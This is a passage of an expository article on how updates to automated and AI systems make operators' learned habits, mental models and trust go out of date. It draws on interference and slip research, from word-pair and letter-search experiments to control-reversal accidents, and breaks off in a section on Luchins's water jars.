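# Negative transfer and outdated mental models when automated systems change behaviour

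## What an operator learns about an automated system, and what an update changes

People who work with an automated system learn how it behaves, and that learning can mislead them once the system changes. Psychologists call it negative transfer when earlier learning makes performance on a new or changed task worse than it would be without that learning. The standard example is a driver who switches from a manual car to an automatic and tries to press a clutch pedal that is not there. The driver can at least see that the car is different, whereas software can change while the machine and the screen stay the same, and its users may be told late, vaguely or never. Office workers, drivers, nurses and pilots all work with software of this kind, and so may the operators of weapons that rely on frequently retrained image-recognition models.

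### What practice leaves behind

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses the term "accumulated calibration" to describe how users of an AI system learn, with practice, what outputs to expect, when to trust them, how to read warnings and how to fit all this into their own decisions. It is useful to separate this learning into action habits, a mental model, a level of trust and an expectation about alerts, because an update may disturb one of these without affecting the others.

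Habits need the least thought. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, proposed that a skilled person has to form only the top-level intention. Once a driver decides to go home, for example, he brakes, adjusts his speed and turns largely without thinking, and he can talk to a passenger except at a few critical points that demand attention. Similarly, an experienced user of a mail program can delete one message while already reading the next.

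A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does, when it errs and how it responds to commands. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe how people build this model through use, adding to their existing knowledge and expectations, and use it to predict what the system will do. The model is partial and sometimes wrong. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, separate functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, from structural ones, which also cover how it works inside. Most operators of an opaque system have little more than a functional model and a memory of the cases where the system failed them.

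The operator's memory of when to trust the system matters most here. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) write the simplest form of this memory as a function *m* that gives each input *x* the value T if the person trusts the system to get it right and F if they do not. A perfect *m* would match the system's error boundary, which separates the kinds of case the system gets right from the kinds it gets wrong.

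Trust is the belief that a system will perform well, and reliance is acting on its output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust more strictly, as an attitude that grows out of beliefs and shapes intentions, and uses "reliance" only for behaviour. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves, and an operator who distrusts a system may still go along with it when there is no time to check. Researchers who record only what people did have therefore not measured their trust.

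Calibration is the match between a person's trust or confidence and the system's actual reliability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do and distrust when trust falls short. They use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability, such as one caused by an update, produces only a small change in trust.

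### Classifiers, thresholds and retraining

Operators who receive alerts also come to expect a certain share of them to be true. Where that share comes from takes some explaining.

Many alerting systems contain a classifier, a model that assigns inputs to categories. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, from Google's machine learning course, uses a spam filter as its example. The model gives each email a score between 0 and 1, and a person chooses the threshold above which the program treats an email as spam. If two emails score 0.99 and 0.51, both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95. A higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms (good mail in the spam folder) and more misses (spam in the inbox).

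A system's output can change even if its model doesn't. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a patient who scores 0.95 on a disease-prediction model in two successive years. Between the two scores, the threshold rises from 0.94 to 0.97, so the patient's classification changes from ill to healthy.

The share of alerts that are true also depends on how common the target is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. Among 10,000 items of which 1,000 are targets, it produces 900 true alerts and 90 false ones, so about 91% of alerts are true. Among 10,000 items with only 10 targets, it produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% are true. An operator who learned what to expect from alerts in one of these settings would be badly wrong in the other, even though the software is the same.

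Retraining means fitting a model again on new or additional data. Developers do it frequently to keep a model current. Google's *Production ML systems* describes a model for predicting flower purchases that was trained only on data from July and August. It works for several months, then fails around Valentine's Day. Retraining can also change which cases the model gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that the usual training procedure compares a new model with the correct answers, without regard to what the previous version got right. A new version can therefore be better overall and still fail on cases that the old one handled. For this reason, some researchers also measure an update's compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one keeps.

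### Three kinds of update

Ferrario and Hatherley list retraining, recalibration, interface redesigns and altered oversight procedures among the changes that can leave a user's mental model fixed on an earlier version. For the operator, the important difference between updates is which part of their learning has gone out of date, and this divides updates into three kinds. A mail program can illustrate all three.

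Suppose an update swaps the Archive and Delete buttons. This changes the controls, but the user still has an accurate idea of what the program does and can find the right button with one glance at the screen. The update conflicts only with a practised hand movement.

An update can leave the buttons where they were but make Delete remove a whole conversation instead of a single message. This changes the program's rules, and it conflicts with the part of the mental model that covers how the program responds to commands. A mode is a state of the system in which a familiar action has a different effect, so an update that adds a mode, or alters when the system enters one, also changes the rules. Norman's example is a text editor in which typing enters text in one mode and gives commands in another. In one experimental editor, a user who typed the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the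 entire manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage.

Finally, suppose the developer retrains the spam filter but leaves every button and command unchanged. The old filter misfiled newsletters, so the user got into the habit of skimming the spam folder for those and ignoring the rest. The new filter makes fewer errors in total and sorts newsletters correctly, but it misfiles invoices from new suppliers. The user's knowledge of where to look for errors is now out of date. Nothing on the screen marks the change, so she may learn of it only when a supplier asks about an unpaid invoice.

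Bansal and colleagues give a hypothetical case with more at stake. A doctor uses a model that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital after discharge. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then deploys a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. Errors per 1,000 patients fall from 50 to 20. If none of the old errors concerned elderly patients and all of the new ones do, the doctor had a chance to catch each of the 50 old errors but will accept all 20 new ones. She will also keep double-checking predictions for younger patients, on whom the model no longer errs.

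For the operator, a new threshold is also a change of this last kind, though its effects are easier to foresee. If the threshold rises and the model stays the same, some old alerts vanish and no new ones appear. Retraining can add and remove alerts at the same time, and users may be unable to understand how or why, a condition known as update opacity. Updates often combine these kinds of change; for example, a release with a new filter may also have new buttons.

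### Slips, false expectations and misplaced trust

Outdated learning does its damage in different ways, depending on what the person knows.

A user may read the notice about the swapped buttons, be able to repeat it, and still delete a message she meant to archive. This is a capture slip, an error in which a well-practised habit replaces the action the person intended. Norman gives the example of a trip to a fish store just off his usual route home. He has to depart from the routine at a single point, and if the intention is not active enough when he gets there, he arrives home without fish. He writes, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says such errors occur in highly trained procedures that need little concentration. It says training cannot eliminate them, but better design can make them less likely.

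A user who never heard of the new Delete rule presses the button she means to press, falsely expecting to lose one message, and loses forty. HSE would class this as a mistake, an error in which someone does the wrong thing believing it to be right. Telling her about the change would have helped, but the user who slipped already knew about it.

Misplaced trust is harder to see. The user knows that the developer has retrained the filter, and may even have read that it now has trouble with invoices, but she adjusts too little and checks the spam folder about as often as before. If the system has become less reliable, this overtrust can lead to what Lee and See call misuse, relying on automation when one should not. If the system has improved, she trusts it too little and risks disuse, rejecting help that would have been good.

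The same kind of update can lead to more than one of these failures, although changed controls do lend themselves to slips. After a retraining changes a system's error pattern, an operator may resolve to examine a certain type of alert and still click it away out of habit, which is a slip. Norman also counts mode errors as slips, although the person has misjudged the state of the system and then does exactly what she intends. If an update changed the modes without her knowledge, "false expectation" is the better description. HSE warns that some errors do not fit a single category. The errors all look the same from outside, so an investigator has to find out what the person knew and meant at the time.

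A drop in performance after an update does not establish negative transfer unless operators are compared with newcomers who have seen only the new version. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) uses the term for prior knowledge that actively interferes, not knowledge that merely fails to help. Suppose experienced operators get 90% of cases right before an update and 75% after it. Their old experience still helps if newcomers get 60%, but it hurts if newcomers get 85%.

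Unlike psychologists, machine-learning researchers use "negative transfer" to describe a model's learning rather than a person's. They often train a model on data from one domain to help it learn in another, and they call the transfer negative when the borrowed data makes the model worse at its new task. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) and *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) both use the term this way.

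### What experiments, field studies and accident reports can show

In a laboratory, researchers decide who gets an update, when they get it, and how the new version differs. They can assign people at random and include the newcomers, or the group with no update, needed for comparison. Bansal and colleagues say they would ideally have studied people at work, but they built a game because in a real setting they would lose direct control over the AI's performance and might end up measuring differences in experts' knowledge of the field. Players of the game decide whether box-like objects are defective. The correct answers are random, so players can't get better at the task itself, and the only thing they can learn is when the AI assistant errs. This isolates the mental model cleanly, but practice lasts for only one game and a wrong decision costs sixteen cents.

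Results from experiments on mental models are also hard to compare, because researchers measure the models in different ways that rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is. Sanchez and colleagues list interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests and drawings among the methods in use. Prediction tests seem the most useful for studying the effects of updates, because they show directly whether a person can still say when the system will fail.

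Unlike the game, field studies involve people with months or years of practice, doing work that matters to them. But a new system often arrives with training courses, extra staff and altered procedures, and researchers can seldom choose who receives it, so they struggle to tell which of these caused a change in performance. Usage records show what people did, but researchers have to guess what they believed. Complaints can reveal beliefs, but only those of people who noticed that something had changed.

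Accident reports can show that a failure happened to trained people with lives at stake, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the operators who met the same change and coped. The cause is also a judgement in hindsight. OSHwiki, the encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, calls human error "an attribution after the fact", and HSE asks investigators to find out why a person failed and not to stop at "operator error". That can be difficult even with good records. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, and for most of the slips he analysed he lacked the information to determine what else had contributed. OSHwiki cites researchers who judged that incident reports are more reliable on skill-based errors, such as slips in practised routines, than on errors in applying rules or knowledge. If so, accident files will tend to understate errors in which the operator did what she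 intended but had false expectations of the system or misplaced trust in it.

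## Memory and skill experiments on old learning interfering with new

Laboratory work on outdated learning began in the 1890s with a card-sorting task. *Interference theory*, MacLeod's history of the field, describes how John Bergström timed people as they sorted 80 cards, each showing one of ten words or pictures, into piles. He then moved the piles and had them sort the reshuffled deck. The second sort took considerably longer, and people often put cards where the old piles had been. People who got new words or pictures for the second sort hardly slowed down, which ruled out fatigue as the cause. Psychologists now call this effect proactive interference, in which older memories hinder the learning or recall of newer ones.

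### Word pairs

Most later experiments used word pairs, which let researchers control what changes between the old learning and the new. A participant studies pairs such as *house–rent*, an example from *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* (2021), until she can supply the second word (the response) when shown the first (the cue). She then learns a second list. Researchers call the first list A-B, where A stands for the cues and B for the responses, and label the second list with letters that show what is new in it.

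| Design | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| A-B, C-D (new cues, new responses) | knee–bone, house–rent | earth–round, table–cook |
| A-B, A-C (old cues, new responses) | knee–bone, house–rent | knee–bend, house–paint |
| A-B, A-Br (old cues and responses, re-paired) | knee–bone, house–rent | knee–rent, house–bone |

The C-D list is the baseline because people who learn it have practised memorising word pairs, which helps with any later list, but have learned nothing that conflicts with it. Suppose they need 10 attempts to master it, while people with an A-C list need 14. The old responses account for the four extra attempts. If someone who had never memorised a list would need 16, both groups still benefit overall from their experience, so interference can occur without a net loss.

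In the A-C design, participants learn *knee-bone* (A-B) and then *knee-bend* (A-C), so *knee* brings *bone* to mind when they need *bend*. Old learning harmed new learning in *Encoding contexts are incidentally reinstated during competitive retrieval* (2022), where 30 participants recalled A-C pairs less well than control pairs, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Their recall of the original A-B pairs was not reliably worse than their recall of control pairs.

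Re-pairing usually causes the most interference, although the learner already knows every word. *Knee* still suggests *bone*, and *rent* now suggests *house* as well. With an A-C list, the learner can rule out *bone* because it isn't on the new list, but with a re-paired list, *bone* is still a correct response to a different cue. Runcie, Baumeister and colleagues (1976), in *Negative Transfer*, found that people responded more slowly to re-paired words when judging whether they had studied a pair. Some of the interference may arise earlier, during learning. Greeno, James and Dapolito (1971), in *A Cognitive Interpretation of Negative Transfer and Forgetting of Paired Associates*, proposed that people carry over the way they encoded each word in its old pair, which makes the new pair harder to store. However, people with a re-paired list don't have to learn the responses themselves, which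 can offset some of the interference when the responses are difficult.

Bergström's moved piles were a form of re-pairing, and so are swapped Archive and Delete buttons. The retrained spam filter is nearly a case of re-pairing, since its user has to swap how she treats newsletters and invoices.

### Osgood's transfer surface

By the 1940s most psychology textbooks taught that the more similar two tasks are, the more they interfere. In 1949 the psychologist Charles Osgood pointed out that this leads to a paradox, because repeating the same task should then cause the most interference, yet repetition is how people learn a task.

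Osgood solved this by treating the similarity of the stimuli (here, the cues) and the similarity of the responses as separate variables. He plotted them as the length and width of a three-dimensional surface whose height shows transfer, positive when old learning helps and negative when it interferes. When the stimuli are unrelated, there is no transfer, whatever the responses are. As the stimuli become more alike, the effect grows, and the responses determine its direction. Old learning helps if the response stays the same and interferes if it changes, though less when the new response resembles the old one. After *house–rent*, for example, *house–lease* should be easier to learn than *house–paint*.

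Both the highest and lowest points of the surface therefore lie where the stimuli are identical. Osgood put the lowest point at directly opposed responses, although he admitted that this part was hypothetical. If he was right, the worst kind of update leaves the screen unchanged but reverses the correct response to it.

Osgood's surface gives an order of difficulty but can't predict the size of a loss. Researchers mostly judged similarity informally or asked a panel to rate it, and Osgood could use only experiments in which it was clear which part of the task had changed. He conceded that this is hard to determine in practical learning, such as studying French and Spanish at the same time. It would be at least as hard for two versions of a classifier. The surface also doesn't cover re-pairing, in which every cue and response is familiar and only the links between them are new.

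### How much old learning there is

In studies that Benton Underwood gathered in 1957, people forgot more of a new list if they had already learned many others. He used the studies he could find that tested a list after 24 hours and also recorded how many lists the participants had learned before it. People with no earlier lists forgot about 25% of the new one, while people who had learned 20 or so forgot about 75%. Psychologists had long believed that people forget most of a new list within a day. Their standard evidence was the forgetting curve of Hermann Ebbinghaus, who had tested only himself and had memorised an enormous number of lists. As MacLeod notes, Underwood concluded that earlier estimates of the rate of forgetting were perhaps three times too high.

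Underwood compared studies that differed in materials and participants as well as in the number of lists learned. But he and a colleague, Greenberg, had already seen the same pattern in a single 1950 experiment. Two days after learning a list of adjective pairs, people recalled nearly 70% of it if it was their first list, but only about 25% if they had already learned several others.

By analogy, an operator who has used ten versions of a system has more old behaviour to confuse with the new than one who has used two. The analogy is loose because Underwood's participants learned each list briefly, whereas an operator may use one version for a year and the next for a week.

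### Reversing an automatic skill

Much of an operator's skill lies in noticing things quickly, which word lists don't test. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, trained four people to search for letters until the search became automatic. On each trial a participant memorised four target letters, then watched 20 frames, each showing two characters for a fifth of a second. Half of the trials contained a target. For two participants the targets always came from the first half of the alphabet and the other letters, the distractors, from the second half. For the other two, the halves were swapped.

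At first, participants detected just over half of the targets. They reached about 90% after roughly 900 trials, by which time they had stopped rehearsing the letters and only glanced at them. After 2,100 trials, or seven sessions, Shiffrin and Schneider swapped the targets and distractors and told the participants about the swap. The detection rate fell well below its level at the start of training. Participants then needed about 2,100 more trials to return to 90%, more than twice as many as the first time.

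This is negative transfer in the strict sense, since the same people had done better as beginners. They knew about the swap, but their attention still went to the old targets, which interfered even when they searched deliberately for the new ones.

The loss was even larger among people who had already done about 20,000 trials of such tasks. Some had looked for digits among consonants, and others for consonants among digits. They detected both of two targets about 80% of the time before the swap and about 20% afterwards. Nearly 1,600 more trials brought little or no recovery. They had all predicted that the swap would make no difference, and the difficulty startled them.

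The same people's performance barely declined when the researchers changed the characters in another version of the task, in which a character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. That version had never allowed an automatic response to form, so they had always searched deliberately and continued to do so. The swap had hurt performance so much because the earlier practice was consistent. An operator gets the same kind of practice from a system that behaves identically for months.

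However, few updates reverse everything at once. There were too few participants for the trial counts to show how long other people would take. The participants also heard a tone after every error. Operators often get no such signal, so they might recover more slowly.

### Suppressed learning and its return

Someone who has learned the word pair *knee–bone* may seem to lose it after learning *knee–bend* well enough to answer without hesitation. In 1954 Briggs tested this by occasionally showing people a cue and asking for the first response that came to mind. The old responses became steadily rarer as people learned the second list, but a day later they had returned without practice. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery. Underwood had found something similar in 1948. Five hours after learning two lists, people recalled the second one better, but after two days they recalled both equally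 well.

A change of setting can also bring old learning back, an effect known as renewal. The psychologist Mark Bouton demonstrated it in rats that had learned to fear a tone because a shock followed it. He then presented the tone without the shock, in a different chamber, until the fear disappeared. When he returned the rats to the first chamber, they feared the tone again. Bouton concluded that the rats had kept the original learning and had also learned that the tone was safe, and that this second lesson depended more than the first on where they had learned it.

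Psychologists still disagree about whether some old associations weaken. Two-factor theory, the leading account in the mid-twentieth century, attributed interference to both competition between responses and the unlearning of old associations. According to MacLeod, most recent computer models of memory rely on competition and changes of context, and the role of unlearning in them is disputed.

A change of context can also reduce interference. In a 1951 experiment that MacLeod describes, people who learned two lists, each in its own distinctive room, later remembered the first list better than people who learned both in the same room. Operators usually don't get this benefit after a software update, because they sit at the same desk in front of the same screen.

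In experiments by Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026), reported in *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, people trying to recall the newer word of a changed pair mistakenly gave the older one more often a day after learning than immediately after. Those who remembered that the pair had changed made this mistake less often. Recalling the old word while studying the new one could link the two in memory, but it also made the old word easier to retrieve, which increased interference among people who later forgot that the pair had changed.

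*Retrieval Competition in Proactive Interference* (2025) reports the opposite effect of delay. On an immediate test, people recalled about 11 percentage points fewer of the changed pairs than of the control pairs. After a delay the gap was only about 2 points and no longer statistically reliable, although a small loss remained if people had studied the first list three times instead of once. The form of the test may explain part of the disagreement, because people could give both the old and the new response, so an old word that came to mind need not have displaced the new one. An operator who has to act can give only one response, so the findings of Cox and colleagues seem the better guide for operators. Those findings suggest that a test on the last day of retraining may overstate how well the retraining has worked.

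### When experience still helps

Experienced people often do better than newcomers on a changed system. The best-known evidence comes from the 1980s, when the psychologists Mark Singley and John Anderson taught typists to use several text editors in turn. Practice with one line editor, which displays and changes text a line at a time, greatly shortened the time the typists needed to learn another, even though the commands were different. It also helped them with a full-screen editor, though less.

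Singley and Anderson explained this by dividing a skill into many small rules, each linking a goal and a situation to an action. Someone who changes text editors has to learn new commands but already knows how to read a marked-up manuscript, find the right place and break a correction into steps. On this account, the rules that both editors share carry over, and most of the others go unused. The main harm Singley and Anderson observed was that people kept using old methods that still worked but took longer than necessary. This resembles the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one.

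These results are compatible with those of the letter searches. Shiffrin and Schneider reversed the one thing their participants had practised, whereas the typists kept most of their skill and replaced part of it. The typists could also see that they were using a different editor, and they had time to think before each command.

However, an average can hide a loss on the cases that changed. Suppose an update changes the correct response in 10 of every 100 cases. An experienced operator gets 81 of the 90 unchanged cases right but only 3 of the 10 changed ones, for a total of 84. A newcomer gets 63 and 7, for a total of 70. The operator's experience helps her overall, but she misses more than twice as many of the changed cases as the newcomer does. If those cases are the dangerous ones, the total is a poor measure of safety.

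A net loss across the whole task is most likely when familiar signals now require opposite responses, when long and consistent practice has made the old responses automatic, and when little of the remaining skill carries over. Time pressure should make the loss worse, since participants had to fall back on deliberate search after the letters were swapped. If an update changes only a few cases, any loss is more likely to be confined to those cases than to affect the whole task.

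It is much harder to say how large such losses would be for operators. Word pairs are arbitrary, so participants can't work out the new answer by reasoning. An operator who knows why a system changed may be able to work out the right response, which would make her loss smaller than the word-list experiments suggest. But she may also have years of practice with the old behaviour, which could make her loss larger, since most of these participants had practised for only minutes or hours.

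The participants also knew when a new list began, and each cue had one correct response on it, so someone who answered *bone* could find out at once that she was wrong. A classifier makes some errors both before and after an update, so an operator who wrongly dismisses an alert may need many such cases to tell whether the system has changed or the errors are due to chance.

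## Habits and slips after controls or procedures change

In 1990 an operator at the ASCOMETAL steelworks in France died in an accident at a machine whose open and closed positions were the reverse of those on the other machines. Besnard and Cacitti (2005) describe the accident in *Interface changes causing accidents* and treat it as a case of negative transfer, in which a movement that was right on the other machines was wrong on this one. Their interpretation was made in hindsight, since nobody could ask him what he had meant to do. But he knew the control was reversed, so ignorance of it can't be the explanation.

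### Swapped keys and a redesigned screen

Besnard and Cacitti followed up the accident with an experiment on 20 students, who used a computer to pack bananas, pears, cherries and strawberries into boxes. *Negative Transfer in Task-based Human Reliability Analysis* (Bolton, Riabova and colleagues, 2023) describes the task. One key made the computer pick a fruit, another moved a marker to the right box, a third put the fruit in and a fourth emptied a full box into a larger container. The students had to pack nine fruits of each type.

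Each student first completed 108 training cycles without an error. Besnard and Cacitti then gave half of them the same screen and four keys, but with a new function for every key. The Return key, for example, had picked the next fruit but now emptied a box. The other students got a new on-screen interface for the same job. All the students knew about the change before they started.

Students with the swapped keys made 1.8 errors on average, compared with 0.3 for students with the new interface. Besnard and Cacitti also counted the errors in which the student's action would have been correct before the change. These averaged 0.89 with the swapped keys and 0.19 with the new interface.

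About half of the errors with the swapped keys were the old response. Random presses among the three wrong keys would hit the old one only a third of the time, which suggests that habit caused some of the errors. Habit doesn't explain all of them, though. Blais, Kerr and Hughes (1993), who studied people using a joystick and a foot control, attributed negative transfer mainly to temporary confusion about what to do. Such confusion could also make a person press a key that was never correct.

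The smaller change did more harm because swapping the keys was a form of re-pairing, which also causes the most interference in word lists. The students saw the same screen and used the same keys, so every step prompted an old action that was now wrong. The new interface had far fewer cues for the old key presses, and because it was plainly unfamiliar, it probably also made the students slow down and look.

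The new interface may have been easier to use, which would explain part of the gap. Testing a group of newcomers on each version would have settled this. Each group also had only about ten students, all playing a packing game. Each student made so few errors that one or two careless students could noticeably shift a group's average, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

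The most important finding for operators is that students who had just worked without error still pressed the old keys after being warned that the keys had changed. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so nobody can say how much the warning helped, but it did not restore the students' performance. Knowing about the reversed control did not save the operator at ASCOMETAL either.

### How a habit takes over

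These errors are capture slips. Norman explained them with a model built from schemas, which are organised pieces of knowledge that can each control part of an action. An intention activates a set of schemas, and each one runs when the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough. The more active a schema is, the looser that match can be.

In this model, a new procedure is at a disadvantage because people usually store it as an exception to the old one, like Norman's detour to the fish store. If the exception isn't active in time, the old schema runs as usual because its conditions are still met. A student who has learned that Return now empties boxes can still press it to pick a fruit, since the screen matches all the old conditions.

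The psychologist James Reason, whom Norman quotes, thought that whether a habit intrudes depends partly on how often and how recently a person has used it. One of Norman's informants had been playing cards and found himself counting photocopies "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King". Mixing old and new equipment is therefore worse in one respect than replacing it all at once, because someone who uses both versions during a shift keeps practising a habit that is wrong on one of them.

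Reason also thought that habits intrude mostly when people are preoccupied. According to Botvinick (2005), both he and Norman expected slips to cluster at decision points, where a person has to stop and check before choosing the next step. For example, someone making coffee who has just added the cream has to remember whether the sugar is already in, and may add it twice if they skip the check. An update that changes one step of a long routine creates a new decision point where the operator has learned that no check is necessary.

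People catch many of their slips, sometimes in mid-movement, but only if something shows them that they didn't do what they intended. Norman describes a woman who poured orange juice into her coffee mug, drank it, and noticed only when she wanted coffee and saw the remains of the juice. When two keys have been swapped, a user who sees the wrong box empty quickly corrects the mistake. But an alert that an operator dismisses by habit may just disappear from the screen, with no sign that anything went wrong.

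Much of the evidence on everyday slips comes from diaries. Reason asked people to write down their slips as they happened, and a British Academy memoir describes how this work led to *Absent Minded?*, his 1982 book with Klara Mycielska. In a later replication, *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips in a week (standard deviation 4.9). Diaries omit slips that people didn't notice or record, so the true number must be higher.

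People who felt more stressed did not record more slips. Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* nevertheless lists stress from fatigue, fear, heat and noise among the things that make errors more likely. Both can be true because how stressed a person generally feels may be a poor guide to the pressure they were under when they made a slip.

Reason's chapter also warns against assuming that a terrible outcome had an equally terrible cause. Managers, journalists and lawyers tend to see a huge blunder behind a death, even when the act was the same kind of slip as turning on a kettle instead of a toaster. Skilled people make such slips too. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found memory failures by pilots in 75 of 1,299 randomly sampled aviation safety reports. They sorted the failures into four themes, one of which was habit capture, and did not regard them as a sign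 of poor expertise.

### Habits that appear only under time pressure

For a long time, psychologists had trouble producing habits in the laboratory. When they trained people to press certain buttons and then changed the rules, most people adapted easily. Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, suspected that the habits had formed but that people had time to override them.

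In one experiment, 22 people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols, which were Phoenician letters. After 4,000 trials over four days, the researchers swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. Participants then practised the new arrangement at their own pace until they had answered correctly five times in a row for each symbol, which took 44 trials on average. The same people needed 40 trials when they did the task with other symbols and had barely practised the original arrangement, so the four days of practice seemed to have left no habit.

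The next test controlled how long participants had to think. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The symbol appeared at a random moment in the 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds, they could only guess. Between 300 and 600 milliseconds, they often gave the old response to the swapped symbols, and with more time they usually gave the correct one.

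The size of the effect depended heavily on timing. In the first 300 milliseconds after an accurate response became possible, old responses were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. In the next 300 milliseconds, the difference was 7 points. Even with about a second to prepare, people with four days of practice were still more likely to give the old response.

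Hardwick and colleagues explain this by a difference in timing. The symbol prompts the old response first, and the mind prepares it but does not yet carry it out. The deliberately chosen response arrives later and replaces it. People who act between these two moments make the old movement. A mathematical model of this account fitted the data better than a model without habits for 17 of the 22 participants.

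In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20 days, a total of 20,000 trials. They needed 76 trials to learn the swapped arrangement at their own pace, nearly twice as many as the people in the first experiment. While learning, they gave the old responses more often, and did so quickly. They seem to have kept the fast pace that had worked well in training, even though nothing now required it. When the tones forced them to respond early, they also gave the old response more often than people with four days of practice.

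The longer practice made the old response ready sooner but did not measurably delay the correct new one. This lengthened the period in which a hasty person would produce the old response. On this reading, the danger of long experience comes more from experienced people acting fast than from old habits becoming impossible to override.

This also helps explain why Shiffrin and Schneider's participants recovered very slowly from a reversal in their letter searches, while Hardwick's adapted in a few dozen trials. The letters appeared only briefly, whereas the Phoenician symbols stayed in view while people learned the new arrangement. Shiffrin and Schneider's task was therefore more like Hardwick's test with the tones than the untimed practice before it.

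The untimed practice is a concern for anyone who retrains operators. A course that lets people work through the new procedure without time pressure, and passes them when they get it right several times in a row, would have passed everyone in this experiment. The old habit would then show up only when someone had to act at once. Hardwick and colleagues give avoiding a hazard while driving as a natural example, and point out that habits might surface most readily when the stakes are high.

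The delays are fractions of a second, so the result applies most directly to quick physical responses, such as hitting a key or a brake. Du, Krakauer and Haith (2022), in *The relationship between habits and motor skills in humans*, call this a "slip-of-action" habit and distinguish it from the many other things that people call habits. The result does not apply in the same way to an operator who spends a minute assessing an image, but it may apply when she clears a queue of alerts with one click each.

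### Predicting slips from a model of the task

If engineers could predict negative transfer before releasing an update, they could choose a design that avoids it. Bolton and colleagues have built a method that attempts this. An analyst first writes out the task as a hierarchy of goals, steps and conditions, detailed enough for software to simulate a person carrying it out. The analyst then scores nine working conditions, such as the time available and the quality of procedures, as helping (+1), hindering (−1) or making no difference (0). The sum, S, runs from −9 to 9, and a formula fitted to a database of human errors turns it into a probability of error at each step. For planning errors, in which a person carries out the wrong procedure, the formula is:

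P = 10^(0.0052S² − 0.2828S − 1.5981)

To represent a design change, the analyst keeps the old version of the changed step in the model. As the simulation runs, the software calculates what share of the conditions that used to call for the old step are present now. The larger the share, the more the software lowers S, by up to two points. Under ideal working conditions, S is 9. If the new situation matches the old one completely, S falls to 7, and the chance of a planning error each time the step comes up rises from about 2 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000. If the error occurs, the simulated person may perform the old step.

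Bolton and colleagues tested the method on the fruit-packing task. It predicted 1.84 errors with the original keys and 2.29 with the swapped keys, while the observed averages were 0.7 and 2.3. The researchers concluded that the predictions were accurate.

The second figure is very close, but the method is supposed to predict the effect of the change, and it did that poorly. It predicted an increase of about 0.4 errors, against an apparent increase of 1.6. The 0.7 may also be the wrong baseline, because it matches the average that Besnard and Cacitti reported for the first attempt on the new on-screen interface, not for the original keys. If so, the method got one number right and had no proper baseline for the other. Bolton and colleagues also chose the score for working conditions and the size of the two-point penalty themselves.

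In a more realistic test two years later, *Validation of a Formal Method for Human Error Rate Prediction* (Son, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), the same group had 29 nursing students enter prescriptions into two versions of OpenEMR, an electronic medical record system. In the original version, users open a search box, look up the drug and click to confirm it. In a simplified version, they type the name directly into the drug field and pick from the matches. The original also accepts a name typed into that field but doesn't check it, so anyone who learned the simplified version first might carry over a risky habit.

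The order in which students used the two versions had hardly any effect on their errors. With the original version, they made errors in 5.4% of prescriptions if they used it first and 5.6% if they used it after the simplified version, a difference that was not statistically significant. The simplified version had an error rate of 3.3% whichever came first, so the quality of the design mattered far more than the order. The model's predictions were within a percentage point of most of these rates, but they depended on the researchers' own score of 9 for working conditions. The students' average scores for the two versions, 2.5 and 1.4, would have produced far higher predictions.

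Son and colleagues suggest that the literature may overstate negative transfer in human–computer interaction. Their result is useful, but the experiment gave old habits little chance to form or to cause errors that the study would detect. The students entered only 50 prescriptions before switching to the second version, and they watched a training video on it first. They then entered the same 50 prescriptions again, so familiarity could have offset some interference. The researchers also did not count an error when a student typed a drug's name into the wrong field out of habit but spelled it correctly.

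They also suggest that the effect may be limited to certain tasks. The studies they cite as finding it involved practised key presses, well-rehearsed mental arithmetic, and steering with hand and foot. In the steering study, by Blais and colleagues, the longer people had used reversed controls, the more errors they made after returning to normal ones, although error rates stayed between 0.75% and 2.25%. Filling in a prescription form is slower and leaves time to look at the screen before acting. Hardwick's participants, too, showed almost no trace of four days' practice when they could take their time.

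## Experiments on whether expertise makes people less flexible

People can usually override an old movement when they have time to think, but the Einstellung effect can keep them stuck on a familiar solution even without time pressure. This raises the question of whether updates are hardest for the most experienced users, who have the most old knowledge to set aside.

### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to work out how to measure an amount of water using three jars of known size. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* lists a typical series. In one problem, jar A holds 21 quarts, jar B 127 and jar C 3, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then pours off enough to fill A once and C twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The same formula, B − A − 2C, solves the next four problems.

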